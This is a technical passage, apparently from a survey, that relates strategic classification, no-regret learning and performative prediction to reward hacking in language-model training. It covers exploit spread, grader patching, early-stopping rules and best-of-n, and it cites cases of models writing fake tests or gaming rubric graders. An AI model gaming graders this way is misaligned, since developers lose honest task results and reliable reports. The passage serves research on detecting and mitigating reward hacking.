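Suppose the designer approves both L and R during the first half of the rounds, then learns that only R should count and switches to the correct rule at once. Applicants who use multiplicative weights have equal totals for L and R at that point, and they move toward R only gradually. With the common step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$, an applicant $n$ rounds after the switch still goes to L with probability $1/(1+e^{n/\sqrt{T}})$. Adding these probabilities over the remaining rounds gives about $0.69\sqrt{T}$ wrongful rejections, or 69 in 10,000 rounds and 690 in a million.

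An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the best record. With $T = 10{,}000$ rounds and $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$, random choices alone make applicants pick L or B about 33 times in the last 5,000 rounds.

Shao and colleagues show that against either kind of learner, any designer must make at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes over $T$ rounds. If applicants instead always chose the option with the best average record, the cautious algorithm would make at most four. The extra mistakes come from the randomness that lets agents learn. Because the total grows without limit, the result rules out the field's usual guarantee, a fixed maximum number of mistakes. A bank might not care much, since the share of rounds with a mistake still shrinks toward zero.

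### Exploiting a learner

Multiplicative weights, EXP3 and several other algorithms are mean-based, which means they almost never choose an action whose total payoff lags far enough behind another's. This makes them predictable, and someone who controls the payoffs can exploit that.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price would earn the seller an average of 1/4 per round, but the seller instead gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 for the second half.

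When the item is worth 1/2 to the buyer, each purchase gains 1/2 in the first half of the game and loses 1/2 in the second. The cumulative gain from buying stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps buying. When the item is worth 1/4, each purchase in the second half loses 3/4, so the buyer stops two-thirds of the way through the game. The seller earns an average of 1/3 per round. With more elaborate offers, the seller can take nearly all of the item's average value of 1/2 per round.

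The buyer with value 1/2 pays twice what the item is worth for half the game and still has no regret, because the buyer's total payoff is zero, the same as for never buying. The model has some empirical support. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing whose bidding was largely consistent with no-regret learning. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the full-extraction result from one buyer to several.

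Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study the same question for games in general. They prove that if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, a player facing any no-regret learner can get close to the Stackelberg value, the payoff from committing first against a best responder. The player commits to a strategy against which one response is better than all others by at least some margin $\kappa$. The learner loses at least $\kappa$ in each round it plays anything else, so a learner with regret $R$ can do so in at most $R/\kappa$ rounds.

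The same calculation shows when a developer can infer anything about an exploit from low regret. With a regret of 263 over 10,000 rounds, an exploit that beats every other option by 0.2 per round can go unused for at most about 1,300 rounds. If its margin is 0.02, the limit is about 13,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole run, so the learner might never use it.

Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, the player can sometimes do better than the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan use this game, where each cell gives the player's payoff and then the learner's, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number:

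| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, $\epsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The player wants the combination of Bottom and Right, but a best responder answers Bottom with Mid. So the player chooses Top for the first half of the game. The learner settles on Left, while Mid builds up a large negative total. The player then switches to Bottom. Left soon falls behind, but Mid takes the rest of the game to recover its losses. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly all of the second half. The player earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages to about 1 a round over the whole game.

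A stronger standard, swap regret, prevents this. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. Here, replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in nearly every round of the second half. Against a learner with no swap regret, the player can't beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round. This also holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, where the two standards coincide.

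Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, reach a similar result for agents who forecast the other player's strategy and best-respond to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that the other player's average strategy over the rounds with a given forecast matches that forecast. The other player's best achievable average payoff then converges to exactly the Stackelberg value, including in strategic classification. Best response can therefore be a good long-run approximation even for agents who never see the current rule, if their forecasts are calibrated.

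A designer may also find it hard to work out how to exploit a learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in general games, computing a near-optimal sequence of moves against a mean-based learner is NP-hard, even for a player who knows the learner's exact algorithm and may randomize. In zero-sum games, best-responding each round to the learner's current strategy comes within the learner's regret of the optimum. Most classifier games are not zero-sum. In lending, for example, the bank and good borrowers both want good borrowers to be approved. But the hardness result covers the worst case, and a simple plan can still work in a particular game, as the table shows.

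A developer who changes the grader during training is like the player who switches from Top to Bottom. Under multiplicative weights, an exploit that an early grader penalized would stay rare under a later grader that rewards it, until its gains had made up for its losses. A policy trained on samples doesn't track gains and losses for actions it doesn't take. Once penalties have made an exploit too rare to appear in rollouts, it receives little further penalty, but the new grader can't reward it until it appears again by chance.

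Ordinary regret is also a poor measure of the designer's own performance, because it holds the submitted features fixed, when agents would have submitted different ones under another rule. Researchers instead use Stackelberg regret, which compares the designer's mistakes with those the best fixed rule would have made if agents had responded to it. Podimata reports that in some classification problems, every algorithm with no ordinary regret has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and vice versa.

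### Far-sighted agents

The learners discussed so far look only at past payoffs and ignore how their behavior affects future rules. A far-sighted agent can exploit the designer. For example, a regular customer might refuse a fair price today so that the seller's algorithm offers a lower one next month.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, model an agent that knows the designer's learning algorithm and values a payoff $k$ rounds away at $\gamma^k$ times its size. To keep such an agent close to its best response, the designer can delay using what it observes. If payoffs are at most 1 and today's action can't affect the rule for $D$ rounds, all the future benefit from misleading the designer is worth at most

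$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent won't give up more than that limit today. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 66 rounds brings the limit below 0.01. The designer then needs a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in the agents' responses. This algorithm learns more slowly because the delay makes its information old. For strategic classification with $d$ features, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues obtain a Stackelberg regret of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round still goes to zero as $T$ grows.

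Policy-gradient training credits each rollout only for its own reward. If a rollout scores poorly now but would lead the developer to adopt a weaker grader later, the update makes that rollout less likely. Training on rewards alone therefore does not directly favor such far-sighted behavior, although a policy that reasons about how developers will respond to its answers might still attempt it.

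## The relative speed of classifier and agent

Whether agents get close to a best response before the rule changes depends on how often the decision-maker, such as a bank, changes it. Zrnic and colleagues let the decision-maker choose how often to update the rule, while agents adapt at a fixed pace. They call a decision-maker proactive if it updates the rule more slowly than agents adapt, and reactive if it updates the rule faster.

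Suppose an email provider leaves a spam filter in place for months. Spammers can keep adjusting their messages until they find what gets through. If the provider instead retrains the filter every couple of hours, and spammers change their messages once a week, they need messages that still work after the provider has retrained on them, and it hardly matters whether a message beats the current filter.

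People sometimes act in anticipation of an algorithm's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and logged back on once fares had surged.

### Why the slower player leads

The model divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower player updates once, and then the faster player updates $\tau$ times. Let $\theta$ be the rule, $a$ the agents' collective action and $R(a, \theta)$ the agents' loss. Zrnic and colleagues assume that agents are rational in one of two senses, depending on which player is faster.

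With a proactive decision-maker, the rule $\theta_t$ stays fixed throughout epoch $t$, and the agents' average loss in that epoch must approach the lowest possible loss against it:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \mathbb{E}\,R(a_{t,j}, \theta_t) \;-\; \min_a R(a, \theta_t) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } \tau \to \infty.$$

With a reactive decision-maker, let $\theta_R(a)$ be the rule that the decision-maker adopts in response to $a$. The agents' average loss over many epochs must then approach the best they could get by choosing one action and living with the reaction to it:

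$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,R(a_t, \theta_R(a_t)) \;-\; \min_a R(a, \theta_R(a)) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } T \to \infty.$$

The proactive condition is no-regret learning against a fixed rule, and gradient descent satisfies it when the agents' loss is convex. The reactive condition is stricter because its benchmark includes the rule changes that other actions would have triggered. Agents can meet it by trying actions and judging each by the loss after the rule has changed in response, provided this loss doesn't differ too sharply between similar actions.

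A proactive decision-maker can approach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads. It can't compute the slope of its loss after agents respond, because it doesn't know how they will respond, so it deploys a slightly perturbed rule, measures the loss at the end of the epoch, and uses the result to adjust the next rule. If the loss after a best response is convex in $\theta$ and the epochs are long enough, the total excess loss over $T$ epochs is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the rule. The bound on the average excess per epoch shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many epochs.

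A reactive decision-maker only has to converge to its best response within each epoch, for instance by gradient descent. Both players' average losses then approach their values at the other Stackelberg equilibrium, where the agents commit first.

The slower player leads because the faster one can finish responding before the slower one moves again. The slower player's outcome therefore depends on the faster player's best response to its choice, which is the problem a Stackelberg leader faces. Standard strategic classification is the proactive case with infinitely fast agents.

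### When both players prefer the agents to lead

A linear regression example shows how much the order can matter. The decision-maker predicts an outcome $y$ from one feature. Before any manipulation the feature $x_0$ equals $y$ exactly, with mean 0 and variance 1. Agents want high predictions, and each can shift the feature by up to 2. If the rule predicts $\theta x$ and everyone shifts by $a$, the decision-maker's loss is

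$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \theta(x_0 + a))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2a^2,$$

and the agents' average payoff is the average prediction, $\theta a$.

If the decision-maker leads with a positive $\theta$, agents shift by the full 2. The loss is then $\frac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^2 + 2\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.2$. If the agents lead, the decision-maker's best response to a shift of $a$ is $\theta = 1/(1+a^2)$. The agents' payoff becomes $a/(1+a^2)$, which is highest at $a = 1$.

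| | Agents' shift | Rule $\theta$ | Decision-maker's loss | Agents' payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, in their regression model, both sides do better when the agents lead if the budget for shifting the feature exceeds 1. Agents who lead limit their shift because a larger one would make the decision-maker rely less on the feature. With a smaller budget, agents use all of it in either order and the outcomes are the same.

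However, agents have a short-term incentive to leave the better outcome. When the shift is 1 and $\theta$ is 0.5, shifting to 2 would double their payoff to 1 until the decision-maker retrained, after which the payoff would fall to 0.4. Agents who follow the slope of their payoff against the current rule would keep increasing the shift until it reached 2, however slowly they moved. They would then have no regret in the ordinary sense, since 2 is the best shift against $\theta = 0.2$, but they would miss the reactive condition by 0.1 per epoch.

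A single applicant faces the same temptation, because one person's features barely affect the retrained rule. This problem doesn't arise in the model, which treats the whole population as one player, but the ride-hailing drivers had to coordinate to act as one.

Because policy-gradient training doesn't directly favor far-sighted behavior, updating more slowly than the grader would not be enough to make a policy the leader.

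Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression in which people who deserve a negative label change their features to get a positive one. They prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead than when the classifier leads, and use simulations to show that both can do strictly better. In the simulations, the slower player used the perturbation method and the faster one used gradient descent.

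One set of simulations used 100 data points with a single feature and ran for 50,000 epochs of 200 inner steps each. With a manipulation budget of 2, and with 10% or 50% of people deserving a positive label, the classifier and the agents both did better when the agents led than when the classifier led. At 90%, this difference disappeared in the long run. With a budget of 1, it disappeared at all three percentages.

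In another set of experiments, with two features and 50,000 epochs of 100 inner steps, agents incurred a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|a\|^2$ instead of having a fixed budget. Both sides again preferred the agents to lead when the penalty was small ($\lambda = 1$). At $\lambda = 20$ the gap between leading and following was smaller, and it disappeared when 90% of people deserved a positive label. The order therefore seems to matter most when many people have a reason to manipulate their features and can move them far.

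In the theory, only the decision-maker can choose its pace. If agents could choose theirs too, and both sides wanted to lead, each might keep slowing down to do so. Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction.

### Tracking from a warm start

The proactive result assumes very long epochs, but Zrnic and colleagues show that a constant epoch length can be enough if agents start each epoch where they ended the last one. Suppose each step closes 10% of the agents' remaining distance to their best response, and an epoch has 10 steps. At the end of an epoch, $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the initial distance remains.

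Now suppose the best response stays about 10 units from the agents' original position and moves by at most 0.1 between epochs. Agents who restart from the original position end every epoch about 3.5 units short. Agents who continue from their last position start each epoch at most 0.1 units farther from the best response than they ended the previous one. After enough epochs, they finish no more than about 0.05 units short, and this error goes to zero if the decision-maker's changes do.

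The theorem covers agents who follow the gradient on a payoff that satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Their best response must also change smoothly with the rule, and epochs must be long enough for the agents to make reliable progress. In the earlier notation for that condition, if $L/\mu$ is 100, the required length is roughly 460 steps. The decision-maker's excess loss then still grows only like $T^{3/4}$. If agents restart from an arbitrary position in every epoch, the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$, so its average never goes away. (The published proof counts the gradual drift of the rule but not its random perturbations. Including them leaves the $T^{3/4}$ rate unchanged.)

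A training run against a fixed grader resembles the proactive case with a single epoch. The developer leads by choosing the grader, and the policy follows by making all its updates against it. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, $\tau$ would be the 10,400 training steps. But the rationality condition holds only in the limit of large $\tau$, and a rare exploit can take far more than 10,400 steps to become the policy's dominant behavior. In that case, training ends before the policy has fully responded to the grader.

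When a developer patches the grader, a new epoch begins. The developer can continue from the latest checkpoint (a warm start) or restart from the base model (a reset). Although no theorem establishes this for language models, a warm-started policy seems likely to stay closer to the best response when the patches are small, and to keep any exploits that survive them. A reset policy has to rediscover those exploits within the new run's budget.

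An experiment with learned graders supports part of the inference and shows where it fails. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter language model over four rounds. Before each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers and trained a new reward model, a grader that predicts which answers people prefer. A much larger model supplied the preferences in place of people. In some runs the policy restarted each round from the same fine-tuned model, and in others it continued from the previous round.

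Restarting was the most robust option. Policies that continued after exploiting an early reward model often failed to recover. On average, their scores from the larger model didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies trained with the same method of combining preference data improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the continued policies' answers becoming less varied.

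So these policies carried over bad behavior, as the inference predicts, but they did not track the best response to the new grader. The two-answer model suggests why. Suppose a policy uses an exploit 99.99% of the time, and a patch then makes the faithful solution worth 0.2 more than the exploit. Under the plain gradient, the faithful solution takes about 25,000 units of time to recover to a probability of one half. A base model that gives the faithful solution 99% of the time would already be above one half. A warm start helps a policy track a changing grader only if the policy still samples the behavior that the new grader scores highest.

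### Populations with memory

Strategic classification is part of the wider field of performative prediction, which studies models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. In the standard version, the data distribution depends only on the model currently in use. Repeated retraining may then lead to a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

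Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the population's past matter as well. If $d_{t-1}$ is the previous distribution and $\theta_t$ the new rule, the next distribution is

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\,\theta_t).$$

The function $\mathrm{Tr}$, called the transition map, is fixed but unknown to the designer. In one of their examples, a share $\delta$ of the population responds to the current rule in each round:

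$$d_t = (1-\delta)\,d_{t-1} + \delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution after everyone has responded to $\theta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a fixed rule, just over half of the population has responded after seven rounds. In another example, groups learn about each new rule with different delays.

In both examples, the population changes gradually, though each member's own change is immediate. The speed of the shift doesn't depend on how rare the new behavior was at first, so there is no long initial period of little change, as there is when a softmax policy learns a rare exploit.

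Memory can prevent retraining from converging. Suppose everyone has the same outcome $d$, the rule predicts it with a single number $\theta$, and the next outcome is $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$. Under squared loss, retraining sets $\theta$ to the last observed outcome. If $d$ and $\theta$ both start at 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the next outcomes are 1.8 and 2.44, and later ones approach 5. If $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the next outcomes are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and later ones grow without limit.

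Without memory, the outcome would be $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, and retraining would converge to 2.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.6$. With memory, raising $\theta$ by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first round but by 1.5 in the long run, because each round's change carries over into the next. A designer who measured only the immediate response would underestimate the feedback.

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining every round converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, if

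$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the next distribution depends on the last one and on the rule, $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The example above has $\beta = \gamma$, so the threshold is $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Without memory, $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$ is enough.

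The stable point may not be the rule with the lowest long-run loss. The two differ by at most $2L_z\varepsilon/(\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore ends close to that rule if the population responds weakly, but the bound becomes loose as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1.

Brown and colleagues used a loan simulation to test whether a designer does better by waiting for the population to settle before retraining. The simulation had three groups, each a copy of a dataset of 18,357 people. One group responded to the current rule, another to the previous rule and the third to the rule before that. Retraining every round always converged in less elapsed time than retraining every third round, though it needed more retrainings when the response was weak or moderate. With a moderate response, the group responding to the current rule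 received about 2% more favorable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group furthest behind, under either schedule.

The designer may also have to track a moving target. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) considers data that also changes for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as seasonal effects. Lee and Zrnic prove that, under similar conditions, the total excess loss from retraining is at most proportional to the initial error plus the total distance that the stable point travels. As with agents who continue from their last position, the error stays small if the target moves slowly. Outside changes can even make the target easier to track, because retraining can tolerate a stronger response to the rule when a smaller part of the data responds.

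### Coupled gradient flows

*Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a population whose members, like the classifier, adapt gradually. Each member changes its features in the direction that lowers a personal cost, while the classifier follows the gradient of its own loss. The equations track the population's whole distribution, so they can show one group splitting into two even when its average barely changes.

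The population's cost includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference distribution, the same kind of penalty that developers often use in reinforcement learning. Under convexity conditions, Conger and colleagues prove exponentially fast convergence to a unique steady state in three cases:

- The population and the classifier have aligned goals, and both move gradually.
- Their goals conflict, and the classifier best-responds at once while the population moves gradually.
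- Their goals conflict, and the population best-responds at once while the classifier moves gradually.

When goals conflict, the penalty must also be strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the population's gain from moving, or the population's objective might have several peaks.

In simulations with conflicting goals, the relative speed of classifier and population affected how the population reached its final state, but not the final state itself. When the population adapted faster, many of its members quickly moved past the classifier's threshold. The classifier then became stricter, and some of them moved back. When the classifier adapted faster, the group past the threshold grew slowly to its final size. When the speeds were similar, the group still overshot its final size, but by less.

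The order of play changed the outcome in the regression example but doesn't here. Here the slower player follows its slope with the other's current behavior held fixed, and doesn't learn how the other would react to a different choice. Regression agents who did the same would end at a shift of 2 whether they were slow or fast. Relative speed gives a player the chance to lead, but to do so the player must also account for how the other will respond.

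The 2023 proofs don't cover players whose goals conflict and who move at similar speeds. *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) covers this case for games in which one player minimizes what the other maximizes. Both players converge to a unique Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone, if the objective is convex enough for the minimizing player and concave enough for the maximizing player. Weaker conditions don't guarantee convergence. *Simultaneous Transport Evolution for Minimax Equilibria on Measures* (2022) gives an example in which the players circle forever at any finite ratio of speeds but converge if one is infinitely faster.

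In another simulation, Conger and colleagues fixed the classifier for the whole interaction. They set it to 2.2, stricter than the 1.5 that minimized its initial loss. Its loss was higher at first, but after the population had responded, it was lower than for a classifier that kept following its gradient, and the population was worse off. The bank's cut-off of 725 worked the same way. A developer who fixes a grader for a whole run could likewise choose one that scores the initial policy's answers less accurately but the trained policy's answers more accurately. To choose well, the developer would have to predict how far the policy will move.

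## Stopping training before the best response is reached

A developer can also limit how far the policy moves by ending the run early. If the grader is flawed, stopping early may produce a better policy than training to the optimum, because true reward often rises for a while before it falls. This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Choosing when to stop is hard because the developer cannot see the true reward.

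### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy $\pi$ by how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later steps counting for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the rewards as weights. The possible values of $\eta$ form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Each reward function defines a direction in this solid, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree.

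If training starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy reward's direction, the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope. The fastest way to raise the proxy is then to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

A simple example uses the failure, faithful and exploit behaviors from the earlier toy model as the three actions in a single state, so the polytope is a triangle. Their proxy rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and their true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 0, in that order.

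| | Failure | Faithful | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Path hits the edge | 0% | 44% | 56% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Path reaches the corner | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Once no failures remain, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace faithful solutions with exploits.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. Suppose a training step takes the policy from $A$ to $B$. They prove that some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$ would fall during this step if and only if

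$$\frac{J_{R_1}(B) - J_{R_1}(A)}{\|\eta^B - \eta^A\|} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|,$$

where $\|R_1\|$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector within the polytope. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, which never increases along the path of steepest ascent. The rule is to stop just before the first step that satisfies the inequality.

In the triangle, the true angle is about 71 degrees and the threshold is 0.71. The proxy rises by 0.75 per unit of distance on the way to the edge and by 0.14 along it, so the rule stops the policy at the edge, where the true reward peaks. By then the policy is past onset and uses the exploit in 56% of rollouts, so the rule prevents a fall in true reward but doesn't prevent hacking.

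The rule can also block useful progress. If a policy replaces failures with faithful solutions without changing its exploit rate, the proxy rises at only 0.57 per unit of distance, so the rule stops training immediately. It does so because some rewards within 71 degrees of the proxy give faithful work a lower score than failure. A developer would dismiss those rewards, but a bound on the angle doesn't exclude them.

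Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward falls in small simulated tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it reduced true reward by an average of about 10% in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. These losses varied widely, but the median in random environments was only about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early increased the final reward.

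If the developer's bound on the angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. With a bound of 10 degrees, the threshold in the triangle is 0.13, and training continues to the corner. For a language model, $\eta$ would also need an entry for every possible reply to every prompt. Developers can estimate $\eta$ from rollouts, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of compute and give noisy estimates.

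### Stopping signals for language models

Developers of language models need a more practical signal for when to stop training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with another model grading each answer against a list of criteria. When a weak model graded the medical answers, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. With a stronger grader, the benchmark score improved until the end of training.

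To compute their signal, they put the criteria in the prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy is to give those answers when the criteria are removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the criteria. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of when a score from three stronger judges peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop the weak-grader runs early.

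This signal doesn't measure qualities that the criteria leave out. With the strong grader on medical questions, the gap kept narrowing throughout training, but judges comparing answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

There are alternatives to stopping training once hacking appears. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read rollouts during training and write penalties for bad behavior that the reward model seemed to encourage. This let training continue longer before quality declined. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted the direction of parameter updates,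 which delayed the use of shortcuts on math problems.

### Best-of-n and gradient training

A developer can also optimize a score without training. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. That answer is an exact best response, but only among the $n$ drawn.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is much faster than training at finding common exploits but much worse at finding rare ones. If an exploit outscores everything else and appears in 10% of samples, best-of-16 returns it 81% of the time with no training. But best-of-$n$ can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely, so an exploit that starts at one in a million stays below 16 in a million. Training doesn't have this limit, because each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have changed.

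The classic comparison is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They then optimized the smaller models' scores and measured the true reward $R$ against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Their fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d).$$

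The constants depend on the reward model, among other things. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$ and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The gain therefore disappears at 4 times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-$n$ and at 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

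Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence to reach its peak. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. In reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and some of that growth may have been unrelated to the score. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

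They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. But *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) later reported that stopping Llama 2 7B's training when a detector found signs of hacking worked better than a KL penalty.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that true reward under best-of-$n$ sampling either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has exactly one turning point. If so, a developer who has true scores for a sample of answers can find the best $n$. But the theorem needs a further condition, such as true reward having at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. Suppose answers are bad (worth 0) below the 50th percentile of proxy score, good (worth 1) from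 the 50th to the 99th, bad from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. The average true reward then rises from 0.49 for $n = 1$ to 0.92 for $n = 5$, falls to 0.06 for $n = 500$, and rises again to 0.63 for $n = 10{,}000$.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-$n$ can be optimal if the initial model gives good answers enough probability and $n is well chosen, but that it gets worse once $n$ is too large. The paper also gives a selection method that avoids this decline by limiting how far it favors answers that were rare under the initial model.

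The latest revision adds the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%, and justifies about 6 more units of KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with best-of-$n$ and with a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the best response under a KL penalty. They left policy training for future work, so Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning still lacks an equivalent update.

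### The cost of assuming the wrong response

A developer who assumes that the policy will reach the best response may defend against exploits more than necessary, for example by making the grader too strict or the run too short. In the two-answer model, an exploit that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has barely grown after 1,000 units of training. If a stricter grader also rejects 5% of correct solutions, the developer loses those solutions in exchange for protection that this run didn't need.

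The argument for blocking exploits even when training might stop before reaching them is that the protection then doesn't depend on the initialization, the training budget or luck. The same grader may be used to train later policies, which may know more exploits or reason more about the grader. However, the protection works only if honest work becomes the best response. Blocking just the highest-scoring exploit can leave a lower-scoring one that training would have reached first.

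The opposite assumption is that the policy moves slowly, which lets the developer choose a grader that is accurate on the answers the policy actually gives. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* provides some evidence for this. It reports that training changed models' internal features slightly and gradually, mostly in features related to formatting, and that adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from training. But this was ordinary improvement, and a rare exploit can spread differently. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned that it could define its own test function, and eventually paired a fake test with an incorrect solution in 49.8% of its responses.

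Suppose a hint in the prompt raises the two-answer model's initial exploit rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The grader and the rewards are the same, but the exploit now takes over after 270 units. After 100 units, its rate is only 1.6%. A developer who checks 50 rollouts at that point has a 44% chance of finding no exploits and could easily mistake the slow start for robustness.

A developer who plans to stop training when hacking appears needs a detector that reacts while the exploit is still rare, because only a small part of the training time before onset remains once the exploit reaches 10% of rollouts.

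### Testing for a fixed number of steps

Developers might test the grader by training against it for a few hundred steps and looking for damage. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* how much the result depends on the initialization. They trained small language models to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. Because they could compute exactly which features had decided each case, they knew the true reward of every rollout. One flawed grader checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so an explanation could score well by citing nearly every feature.

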